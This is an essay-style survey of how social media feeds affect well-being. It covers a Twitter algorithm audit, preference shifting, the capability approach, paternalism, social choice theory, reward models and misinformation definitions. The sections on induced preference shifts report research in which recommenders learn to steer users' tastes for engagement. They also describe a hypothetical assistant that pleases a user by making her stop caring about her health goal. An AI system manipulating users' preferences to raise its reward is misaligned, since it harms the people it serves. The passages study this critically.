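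| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

On a normal curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations moves a tweet from the 50th percentile for anger to the 68th. The difference in how much readers wanted the tweets is far smaller, at 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets that difference is negative, and the algorithm's selection falls to about the 43rd percentile for how much readers wanted it.

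Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with a feed of the newest tweets, so their behaviour favoured the algorithm. Their answers in the audit favoured it only slightly overall and went against it on politics. This counts against the claim that people choose what they want, but mainly for political posts. For the rest of the feed, the audit weakly supports that claim.

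The algorithm's tweets made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, since platforms test their rankings partly on whether users return. A hedonist can't tell from these results whether readers' balance of pleasure over pain improved, because that depends on how much happiness makes up for a given amount of anger, which the researchers didn't try to settle.

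The researchers compared the algorithm's selection with tweets from accounts people already followed, so they could separate the algorithm's effect from people's choices about whom to follow. The separation isn't perfect, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' emotions and politics, and its answers broadly agreed with the participants'.

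### Ranking by what people say

If users' behaviour is a poor guide to what they want, a platform could ask them and rank by their answers. Milli and colleagues tried a version of this with the tweets they had collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and built a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those the algorithm selected.

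Most of the improvement, though, came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the opponents as before. It did no better than the algorithm at improving how readers felt about their opponents. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore surround them with opinions they already hold.

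This is a problem for anyone who hopes that considered wishes are always better than impulsive ones. Earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be different because people endorse it on reflection. If they are right, a reader who wants to see less of her political opponents isn't mistaken about her own preferences, and a desire theorist has no grounds for overruling her.

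The test drew each new feed from only about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had already picked. Readers might have welcomed polite posts from opponents if there had been more of them. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing readers more from their own side.

Asking people immediately after they read something may not reveal their considered wishes. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of chatbots, which developers train partly on users' ratings of single answers. Although a rating is an explicit judgment, a user may give it as quickly as a like.

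The audit is also dated, because its effect sizes describe the feed of early 2023, before X removed its hand-engineered features. Later work gives some idea of what has lasted. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which studies whose accounts the algorithm makes visible, can't show whether the feed has changed because it reuses the data from 2023. But *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites other audits of X which found that the algorithm favours emotional and toxic posts. The Stanford study of X's feed also found a gap between what the algorithm selects and what users say they value, although users weren't asked whether they wanted each post.

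In an experiment described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), people who switched from a chronological feed to one curated by the platform engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected how much people disliked supporters of the other party, so the worse view of opponents that Milli and colleagues recorded after single tweets may not last. The shift in opinions raises a different problem for the argument from engagement, because it suggests that a feed meant to give people what they want can also change what they want.

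### When the feed changes what people want

Even if people always chose what they want, it would be unclear whether getting it is good for them if the feed had shaped what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more.

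In their example, Bob now values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, but would value it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0 and the system has ten chances to show him one. If it does so every time, he hates the first showing, which converts him, and enjoys the other nine, for a total of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. If the aim is to satisfy whatever wishes Bob has at each moment, the system should convert him. By the standards he had at the start, the same ten showings are worth −1,000.

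This matters for recommender systems because some companies train them by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is usually engagement, which depends on the user's state of mind when she clicks. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a system in effect maximises the first total, so it can increase its reward by changing users into people who are easier to please.

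The system could instead follow the wishes people had before it influenced them. That protects Bob, but only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer, the system would have to keep reinforcing his belief, even if he would otherwise have outgrown it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They give a similar example of a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, and then encourages those habits.

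People's earlier wishes can also rest on a mistaken idea of what later life will be like. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate a poet's life. Similarly, if a feed encourages a teenager who longs to be a full-time influencer, it could fulfil her current wish but leave her with a life she dislikes.

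We can't work out whose wishes should count from the numbers in Bob's case. A woman might find chess videos tedious until her feed shows her so many that she comes to love the game. With the same values of −100 and +100, her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet most people would say the feed did her a favour. Any rule that considers only how strongly people want things before and after must treat the two cases alike, even though we think Bob was misled and the woman learned something.

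Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when people's wishes change. Every definition either rewarded influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

Edelman and colleagues want models of value that distinguish changes of wishes that a person endorses on reflection from those that result from manipulation or outside pressure. This seems right for the chess player, but endorsement after the fact isn't enough to make a change fine. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant finds that it can satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health, and she ends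 up eating badly and being content with it. She endorses the change, though the Alice who made the request would have been horrified. To object, we have to look at how the change came about, for instance whether the system gave her true information or made her stop caring.

### A simulated feed that steers its users

The earlier paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure such steering in a simulation. The simulated users' tastes drift towards whatever they expect to be shown. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. One recommender optimised only for the next choice, and another learned to maximise engagement over the whole series of choices.

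The researchers then valued the items users had chosen in three ways: by the tastes users had at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random items. They also trained a third recommender to do well on all three measures at once.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
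| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-run engagement looks best if we judge it by the tastes users ended up with, but by their initial tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. Looking only one step ahead made the recommender steer users' tastes less, but it still steered them.

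The third recommender did much better when judged by users' initial tastes, as its designers had trained it to do. It got about 30% less engagement than the long-run recommender, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would. The measure based on random items also has a questionable baseline. The researchers meant it to approximate how people's tastes would develop without a recommender, but people without one wouldn't see posts at random. The measure could also penalise a feed for giving someone a new interest, such as chess.

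The simulation shows that a system can have an incentive to steer people and can learn to do it, but not how often this happens. The researchers deliberately chose conditions that would reward steering, and they noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### What people are able to do

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, and relies less on what they want at a given moment. The same resource can give two people very different abilities. For example, a job advertisement in a feed is useful only to someone who can read it, has the qualifications and lives where employers would hire a person like her.

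London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this approach into a formal definition of when an AI system benefits someone. They begin with the set of lives open to a person, given her resources, her characteristics and the society she lives in. They distinguish her considered values, which reflect her idea of a good life, from her passing preferences. A feature that improves her options only according to her passing preferences is a weak benefit. Their example is a voice-controlled speaker that saves its owner from reaching for her phone. By the same reasoning, a feed with funnier videos is a weak benefit for most people but could be a meaningful one for someone learning to write comedy.

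A benefit is meaningful if it improves a person's access to basic capabilities or helps her advance her own plans. For basic capabilities, London and Heidari draw on Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others and play. For a person's own plans, let $Q$ be the lives open to her before the system affects her, $Q'$ the lives open to her afterwards, and $M$ the lives in $Q$ that no other life in $Q$ beats by her considered values $v$. The system benefits her if

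$$\forall b \in M \;\exists b' \in Q' : v(b') \succeq v(b) \quad \text{and} \quad \exists b \in M \;\exists b' \in Q' : v(b') \succ v(b)$$

For each of the user's best options before, there must be one afterwards that is at least as good, and at least one of her best options must have improved. One life is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on every one of her goals.

Suppose a user cares about making music and spending time with her family. One of her two best options rates 5 for music and 3 for family, and the other rates 3 for music and 5 for family. A new feature introduces her to musicians who live nearby, which raises the first option's music rating to 6. This is a benefit, because she has lost nothing. But suppose the feature also sends notifications that interrupt family dinners, which lowers the second option's family rating to 4. Now none of her options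 is as good for her family as the one she lost, and the gain in music can't make up for it. London and Heidari would say this change is not beneficial and is also impermissible, because they hold that a system must not take away any of a person's best options without replacing it with something at least as good. They also require that a system never leave someone unable to reach the minimum level of the basic capabilities.

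The definition is strict because London and Heidari reject the idea that everything in a life can be measured on a single scale. The definition explains why the poet with imaginary admirers is badly off if her plans include having readers, and why the train enthusiast gains little from news and clubs that play no part in his plans. It also explains how a feed can be bad for someone who enjoys it. If the feed weakens her ability to put the phone down, an evening with her family may no longer be a real option.

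However, London and Heidari treat a person's considered values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work. We therefore can't use their definition to decide whether to judge Bob's feed by the values he had before or after it changed him. They also assess the options open to a person before she chooses, not what she ends up doing. A feed that leaves every option open but makes the worst one tempting could pass their test, unless we count the temptation as a loss of ability.

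### The charge of paternalism

If what is good for people can differ from what they choose, someone may use that difference to justify overruling them. A platform might hide late-night videos because it thinks its users should be asleep, or replace celebrity gossip with science because knowledge is on a list of things that are good for people. Critics call this paternalism and argue that adults are entitled to make these choices themselves. The capability approach seems open to this criticism because it lists capabilities that everyone is supposed to need.

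London and Heidari reply that capabilities are options, which people may decline. Someone who could rest but prefers to work long hours has the capability for leisure, and respecting her means letting her work. Someone who works the same hours because she has no alternative is wronged. A feed designed on this principle would make sure that a user can stop, find reliable information and reach her friends, but would still let her watch gossip all night if she chose.

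London and Heidari accept that overruling someone is occasionally justified. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation on a subway platform steps onto the wrong train, and a friend pulls him off it. The friend knows where the man wants to go, the man is unaware of a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and the pull does him less harm than the wrong train would. They require all of these conditions.

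A platform that silently overrules its users will seldom meet these conditions. It can only estimate what they value, and London and Heidari expect such estimates to be wrong often. A user who is up at two in the morning usually knows that she will be tired the next day. Most importantly, the platform nearly always has time to tell her something instead of acting without her knowledge. So their account supports warning her or asking her a question much more than secretly removing what she is looking for.

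Ranking is a harder case than hiding, because a feed has to put something first and the user hasn't yet chosen anything that the platform could overrule. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that ranks by engagement ends up serving the impulsive self at the expense of the reflective one, even though it may seem to stay out of its users' decisions. If it does so for the money, it also can't cite concern for its users as a justification. London and Heidari discuss platforms that profit from engagement that harms users under the heading of exploitation, which they distinguish from paternalism by whose benefit the stronger party seeks.

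The easiest restrictions to defend are those that users place on themselves. London and Heidari give the example of software that limits a person's time on social media after she decides, in a calm moment, that she wants it to. The designer must still decide how easily she can remove the limit. Suppose a user sets a thirty-minute limit at noon and wants to remove it at midnight. If one tap removes it, the limit is useless against the impulse she was worried about. If she can never remove it, the app holds her to a wish she may sincerely have given up. Delaying the removal until the next day would stop most impulses and still let her change her mind.

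## Adding up benefits and losses across people

Even if we knew exactly how good each feed was for each person, we would still need an aggregation rule to compare the feeds overall. An aggregation rule combines many people's gains and losses, or their rankings of the options, into a single ranking.

Suppose a network has three equally large groups of users (video fans, news readers and hobbyists) and must choose one feed for all of them. The options are engagement ranking, chronological order and bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Bridging suits hobbyists badly because few outsiders approve of posts about a hobby such as beekeeping. The table uses invented numbers to show how well life goes for each member of a group under each feed.

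| Feed | Video fans | News readers | Hobbyists | Total | Lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Chronological | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Bridging | 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 6 |

Engagement ranking has the largest total, chronological order is best for the worst-off group, and bridging has the highest median. Utilitarians would choose engagement ranking for its total, because they think a benefit of a given size matters equally whoever gets it. The philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off, which suggests chronological order. The median shows how the feed treats a typical user.

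Each rule also leaves out something important. Under the total, the fans' 10 makes up for the hobbyists' 2. A network that judged only by the worst-off group would keep chronological order even if engagement ranking gave the fans 1,000. One that judged only by the median would keep bridging even if the hobbyists fell from 1 to −100. Gains can also be uneven in practice. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings gave consumers substantial but uneven gains over a uniform bestseller list.

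The numbers in the table are for a network where everyone has the same feed. They might change if each group had its favourite feed, because hobbyists who switched to chronological order on their own would still see posts written for engagement ranking. If the numbers stayed the same, the groups would get 10, 7 and 5, which is at least as good as any single feed on all three rules. Other decisions, such as which posts to remove from the network, apply to everyone at once.

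The network could also let its users vote on each pair of feeds. Video fans rank engagement first, then bridging, then chronological order. News readers rank bridging first, then chronological order, then engagement. Hobbyists rank chronological order first, then engagement, then bridging. Two of the three groups prefer engagement to bridging, two prefer bridging to chronological order, and two prefer chronological order to engagement. Two-thirds of users would therefore vote to replace whichever feed the network adopts.

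The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. Holding the votes in rounds doesn't help, because whoever sets the order of the rounds can then choose the feed. If the first vote is between engagement and bridging, engagement wins and then loses to chronological order, but if it is between bridging and chronological order, bridging wins and then loses to engagement.

### Arrow's theorem

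A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based only on people's rankings has some fault of this kind. The modern version of his theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents it, has five conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
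2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking puts it higher.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, not on where they place any other option.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

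Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options and a finite number of people. Majority voting, for example, meets every condition except social ordering.

Giving up unrestricted domain works if people's preferences have the right pattern. Suppose feeds differ only in how much politics they contain, and each user likes a feed less the further it is from her favourite amount. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting among an odd number of such people never produces a cycle, and that the median person's favourite wins. Our three feeds don't fit this pattern, because each is some group's last choice, and nobody with such preferences would rank the middle feed last. Real feeds also differ in many ways. Discussion may help by getting people to focus on one dimension, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*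 cites some evidence for this from organised public deliberations.

Another option is to give up social ordering and rank one feed above another only when everyone agrees. In our example, the three groups don't all agree on any pair, so this rule would rank no feed above another. A milder change is to require strict preferences to be consistent but not ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every rule this allows gives each member of some group a veto.

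Without the weak Pareto condition, a law could declare chronological order best even if everyone preferred another order. Overruling everyone is hard to defend, though unanimity is sometimes a poor guide. The Encyclopedia gives the example of two men who both want a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, two rival authors might both want engagement ranking because each expects to rank above the other. Without the non-dictatorship condition, the network could adopt its owner's ranking.

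Most familiar voting methods violate independence. In the Borda count, a feed gets 3 points from each group that ranks it first, 2 for second place and 1 for third. All three of our feeds get 6 points. Now suppose the video fans move bridging to last place, below chronological order. Chronological order rises to 7 points and beats engagement, which still has 6, although no group has changed which of those two it prefers.

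A voter can exploit this by insincerely ranking her favourite's strongest rival last. When critics pointed this out to Jean-Charles de Borda, he is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite later proved that if a voting rule always picks one winner and at least three candidates can win, it sometimes rewards lying unless one voter dictates the result. A platform that ranks by users' stated wishes gives them the same incentive to lie.

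### Comparing one person's good with another's

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings of the options. Such a rule can take into account that video fans prefer engagement ranking to chronological order and news readers prefer the opposite, but not that switching to chronological order would lower each fan's benefit by 5 and raise each news reader's by only 1.

If we can use those numbers and compare them between people, Arrow's theorem no longer applies. Ranking feeds by their total works for any set of numbers, never produces a cycle and respects unanimous preferences. It also compares any two feeds using only the numbers for those two, and it lets no single person dictate the ranking. Ranking by the worst-off group or by the median meets the same conditions. *The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) traces Arrow's result to leaving out information about how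 strongly people prefer things.

Amartya Sen showed that having numbers for people's well-being is not enough to add it up. We also have to know whether one unit for a news reader is as large a benefit as one unit for a video fan. Suppose each group's numbers come from its own scale, as temperatures can come in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We could then double the news readers' numbers, from 4, 5 and 7 to 8, 10 and 14, without changing anything about their lives. The totals would become 20 for engagement, 20 for chronological order and 21 for bridging, so bridging would win.

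To find the worst-off group, we need to compare levels of well-being instead of units. Suppose we discover that hobbyists have much better lives than we thought and should get 10 more points under every feed. Every feed's total rises by 10, so engagement still has the largest total. But the lowest scores are now 4 for engagement, 5 for chronological order and 6 for bridging, so bridging is best for whoever is worst off.

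Multiplying the groups' scores gives a ranking that doesn't depend on each scale's units, but does depend on where each scale has its zero. The products in the original table are 80 for engagement, 125 for chronological order and 42 for bridging. Doubling the news readers' numbers doubles all three products, so chronological order still ranks first. Giving the hobbyists their extra 10 points changes the products to 480, 375 and 462, so engagement ranks first. Anyone who uses this rule therefore needs a baseline for each person, and people disagree about baselines.

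Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. Nobody can feel two people's pleasures and compare them. The problem looks worse for a desire theorist. A user's choices may show that she wants music more than news, but not that she wants music more than her neighbour wants sleep. An objective list theorist can at least compare how much sleep two people get, though she still has to decide how much an hour of it benefits each.

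People compare one person's welfare with another's all the time. A parent decides which of two crying children needs help more, and usually has good reasons. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that economists' insistence on using only information from people's choices left them without an accepted language for discussing richer information about welfare. It argues that this restriction also made Arrow's theorem look like a disturbing paradox and discouraged work on social welfare.

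Researchers who study feeds already rely on comparisons between one person's gains and another's losses. Allcott and colleagues averaged the emotional effects of leaving Facebook, so one person's improvement could offset another's decline. Bursztyn and colleagues gave a dollar the same weight for rich and poor students when they averaged the prices students put on TikTok. Someone who rejects all such comparisons can accept these averages as descriptions of survey answers or prices, but not as measures of how much good a change does overall.

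Users can grade feeds without a full numerical scale. If every user rates each feed as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, the network can choose the feed with the highest median grade. This rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions when they are adapted to grades. However, users have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one user calls any tolerable feed excellent and another never goes above acceptable, their grades may carry no more information than their rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's then applies.

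### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Once we can compare people's well-being, we still have to choose between the total and the other rules. The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding in 1955. It concerns gambles, such as a coin toss that decides which feed a network adopts, and has three premises:

1. Expected value for each person: a gamble is as good for someone as the average of its possible outcomes for her, weighted by their probabilities.
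2. Expected value for society: a gamble is as good for society as the average of its possible outcomes for society, weighted in the same way.
3. Unanimity: if two gambles are equally good for every person, they are equally good for society.

It follows that the value of an outcome for society, $W$, is a weighted sum of its values for the people in it:

$$W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n + c$$

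Here $U_i$ is the value for person $i$, $a_i$ is that person's weight and $c$ is a constant.

To see why, suppose a coin toss decides between the engagement and bridging feeds, giving the video fans an average of 8, the news readers 5.5 and the hobbyists 1.5. Suppose also that a fourth feed would give them those amounts for certain. Everyone does equally well on average with the fourth feed and the coin toss, so unanimity implies that the two are equally good for society. The coin toss's value for society is its expected value, which is halfway between the values of engagement and bridging. A feed that is halfway between two others for everyone must therefore be halfway between them for society. The same reasoning applies to any pair of feeds and any odds, and only a weighted sum always has this property.

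Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. To get the simple total, he also needs everyone to count equally, but equal weights mean little unless we can compare one person's units with another's, so his argument doesn't resolve Arrow's doubts about comparison. Sen and the economist John Weymark also argued that if we get the numbers $U_i$ from people's choices between gambles, they may partly reflect how much people dislike risk, so adding them up may not give total well-being.

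The most common objection is that a total ignores how well-being is distributed. Adding favours engagement ranking at 10, 4 and 2 over chronological order at 5, 5 and 5, even though engagement ranking leaves the hobbyists with less than half of what they would have under chronological order. Harsanyi's defenders answer that a good measure of well-being already accounts for part of the concern for equality, because an extra hour of videos does less for someone who has watched all evening. But the table already measures well-being, so this reply can't satisfy someone who still objects to the gap between 10 and 2.

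The economist Peter Diamond's version of the objection is against judging choices by their expected value for society. Suppose a network has one prominent slot and two equally deserving new authors, Ann and Ben, who would benefit equally from it. Giving the slot to Ann is as good for society as giving it to Ben. Harsanyi's premise then implies that tossing a coin for the slot is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

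Rejecting the total in favor of equal results also has a drawback, because it can give everyone a worse prospect. Suppose nobody knew which of the three groups they would belong to, and each person had an equal chance of being in any of them. Everyone could then expect 5.33 from engagement ranking, compared with 5 from the equal results of chronological order. An egalitarian can answer that real hobbyists already know they are hobbyists, so it does little for them that they would have accepted the gamble if they hadn't known. The disagreement is about whether a prospect that nobody actually faces should decide what people get.

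### Control over one's own feed

All the rules so far let one person's gains or preferences count against another's, whatever they are about. Many people think some matters should be left to the individual. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gives the example of whether someone sleeps on his back or his belly, which should be up to him even if most of the community minds. He proved that even a very weak form of this idea can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences.

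In his original example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of Prude's discomfort. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reading the book is better than nobody reading it, and nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the three judgments form another cycle. Sen's theorem is that no rule can accept all possible preferences, avoid cycles, satisfy weak Pareto and let at least two people each decide between at least one pair of options.

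Something similar can happen with a feed. Suppose a platform can show slaughterhouse footage to an animal rights activist, to a man who eats meat, or to neither. The activist would most like the man to see it, but would rather watch it herself than have nobody see it. The man would most like nobody to see it, but would rather watch it himself than give the activist more material for her campaign. If each controls their own feed, the activist sees the footage and the man doesn't. But both would prefer that the man see it instead of the activist, so a platform that tried to satisfy all their preferences would show it only to him, even though she wants to watch it and he doesn't.

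One response is to ignore meddlesome preferences, meaning those about what other people read or watch. The activist and the man would then each get what they want in their own feed. Another is to apply unanimity to the choice of rules, such as who controls a feed, but not to every result of those rules. Some critics also reject Sen's way of describing rights. They would say that a user controls her feed if her mute button works, whether or not a social ranking matches her choices. These all seem to be good reasons for a platform to give users' choices about their own feeds priority over other people's wishes about those feeds.

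But a platform shouldn't ignore every preference about other people's feeds. If a false rumour about a shopkeeper spreads on a network, her wish that other people not see it isn't meddlesome, because she could lose her customers.

### People without accounts

The shopkeeper may not use the network at all, in which case she doesn't appear in our table. Including people like her can easily change which ranking has the larger total, because engagement ranking leads chronological order by only 1 point. If the affected non-users are as numerous as one of the three groups, chronological order comes out ahead when engagement ranking leaves each of them more than 1 point worse off than chronological order would. If they are ten times as numerous, a loss of more than a tenth of a point each is enough. Non-users can also gain, for example if a feed makes their neighbours better informed.

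Stray and colleagues note that recommendations in online shops could change what people buy on a large scale, with economic and environmental effects far beyond the shoppers. They also warn that society may suffer if designers focus only on individual well-being.

Even systems designed for users' welfare can ignore their effects on other people. Uğurel and Yabe propose that software should recommend an outing only if its benefit to the user is likely to outweigh the burden of the journey. An alternative test allows a recommendation only if it is expected to benefit her nearly as much as her best option. Both tests consider only the user, so a trip can pass them and still add to traffic or to the noise for people who live near a popular bar. They also cite a simulation in which recommendations made each person's visits more varied but concentrated crowds at places that were already popular.

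Losses to non-users are hard to measure with the usual experiments, which change the feeds of randomly chosen users. A non-user will probably know people in both the changed and the unchanged groups, so there is no unaffected group to compare her with. A better experiment would change feeds across whole towns or campuses and compare everyone there, including non-users, with people in places where feeds stayed the same.

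The most direct figure so far comes from a study by Bursztyn and colleagues, in which students without TikTok accounts would have paid an average of $65 for other students to leave the platform. That amount may include real losses, such as losing the company of friends who are looking at their phones. It may also include disapproval of how other people spend their time, which a platform would have some reason to ignore.

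### Social choice in AI alignment

Chatbot developers also have an aggregation problem, because they train models on the judgments of many people who disagree. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model whose scores predict which answer people prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use social choice theory, the study of aggregation rules, to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it.

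The usual method already contains a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on this and trace the key equation back to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. The standard reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does. An answer's rank depends on how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that are widely acceptable, and critics of the Borda count say it rewards blandness.

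If our network used this method to choose a feed, all three feeds would get the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. Suppose the engineers then add a second, nearly identical version of engagement ranking. Chronological order beats both versions, so it now wins 56% of its comparisons, compared with 50% for each engagement feed and 44% for bridging. The result changes even though the engineers have learned nothing new about what users want. Researchers have found a way to give near-duplicates less weight, but someone has to define how similar two options are.

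A practical reward model has to score new answers too, so it calculates all its scores from the same set of parameters instead of setting each one independently. The survey describes a proof that such a model can rank answer A above answer B even when everyone who compared them preferred B. Adjusting the parameters to fit many other comparisons can reverse the order of A and B. The method can therefore violate unanimity, which the Borda count itself satisfies.

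Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. If half of users slightly prefer one answer and half slightly prefer the other, the totals look the same as if both halves felt strongly. Halpern and colleagues report limits on how much welfare can be lost as a result. Let $\eta$ measure how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. In the worst case, when $\eta$ is large, the best available answer gives people at least about $\eta$ times as much welfare on average as the one the standard method selects. More reliable choices make the problem worse because a person who always chooses the better answer gives the same response whether she prefers it a little or a lot.

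Another method, the maximal lottery, reduces the worst-case ratio to about $\eta/2$, and no rule that gets one comparison from each person can do better. The lottery chooses probabilities for the options so that no alternative would beat the mixture in a majority vote on average. For our cycle, it gives each feed a probability of one-third. This avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily, but the hobbyists would get only 2.7 on average, compared with 5 under chronological order. The lottery can't protect them because it uses only votes, which don't show that they are the worst-off group.

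If developers ask each person for two comparisons instead of one, they can, under some assumptions about how people's preferences vary, work out the mix of preferences in the population. They could then apply whichever rule they chose, including one that favours equality. They could also train separate reward models for different groups, or adapt one to each user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow what people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they note calls to limit it. A limit would apply to all users, including those better off without it, so developers would again have to weigh some people's losses against others' gains.

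## Misinformation and the weighing of losses

To add up the losses a feed causes, we have to know what counts as a loss and how large each one is. This is hard for misinformation because people disagree about what it is, even though almost everyone thinks it is bad. *False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett et al., 2026) counted 118 academic papers from 2011 whose database records contained the word "misinformation", and 3,380 from 2023. *Defining Health Misinformation* (Pope, Byrne et al., 2026) cites an estimate that up to 85% of research papers don't define the term.

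### One true story, four definitions

In January 2021 a Florida newspaper reported that Gregory Michael, a doctor, had died suddenly after a COVID-19 vaccination. The Chicago Tribune republished the article under a headline that began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and said that the CDC, the US public health agency, was investigating. More than 54 million people in the United States saw the story on Facebook, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024). The article was accurate and made clear that the authorities had not established a link between the vaccine and the death, but many users would have seen only the headline.

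| Definition of misinformation | Does the headline count? |
|---|---|
| False statements | No |
| Misleading statements, even if true | Yes, if readers conclude that the vaccine killed him |
| Statements contrary to expert consensus | Not for what it states, but perhaps for what it suggests |
| Deliberate deception | Only if someone spread it in order to deceive |

Few researchers define misinformation by falsehood alone, though that is the simplest test. In *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay et al., 2023), only 11% of 150 academics defined it as false information, while 43% chose "false and misleading information" and 30% chose false and misleading information spread unintentionally.

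A consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, covers anything "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading". The Tribune's headline is one of its examples, because it implied that the vaccine had caused the death when there was no evidence of this. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading posts, calls this an unsupported inference. If one in a thousand healthy people of the doctor's age dies each year, and a million of them get an injection that does nothing, about 38 will die within two weeks of it. A headline about one of those deaths would be true but give readers almost no evidence about the injection.

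Whether the headline misleads also depends on the reader. Someone who concludes that officials are looking into a death has understood it correctly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that he doesn't think it useful to call the story misinformation. Other political scientists tend to agree. In the survey, 22% of them counted clickbait headlines as misinformation, compared with 54% of psychologists and 65% of computational scientists.

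Another approach is to defer to experts. *Health misinformation*, the protocol for a study of the concept, quotes a 2020 definition that covers whatever the relevant experts consider incorrect on the best evidence available at the time, so a verdict can change with the evidence. But a committee of the American National Academies that tried a similar definition had to ask when something becomes a consensus and when people may legitimately dissent from it. Researchers often use official guidance instead. Pope and colleagues describe a study that counted as misinformation anything that appeared to contradict official childhood vaccination recommendations. Another study counted parents' opinion that a vaccine was unnecessary, though no experiment could show that opinion to be false.

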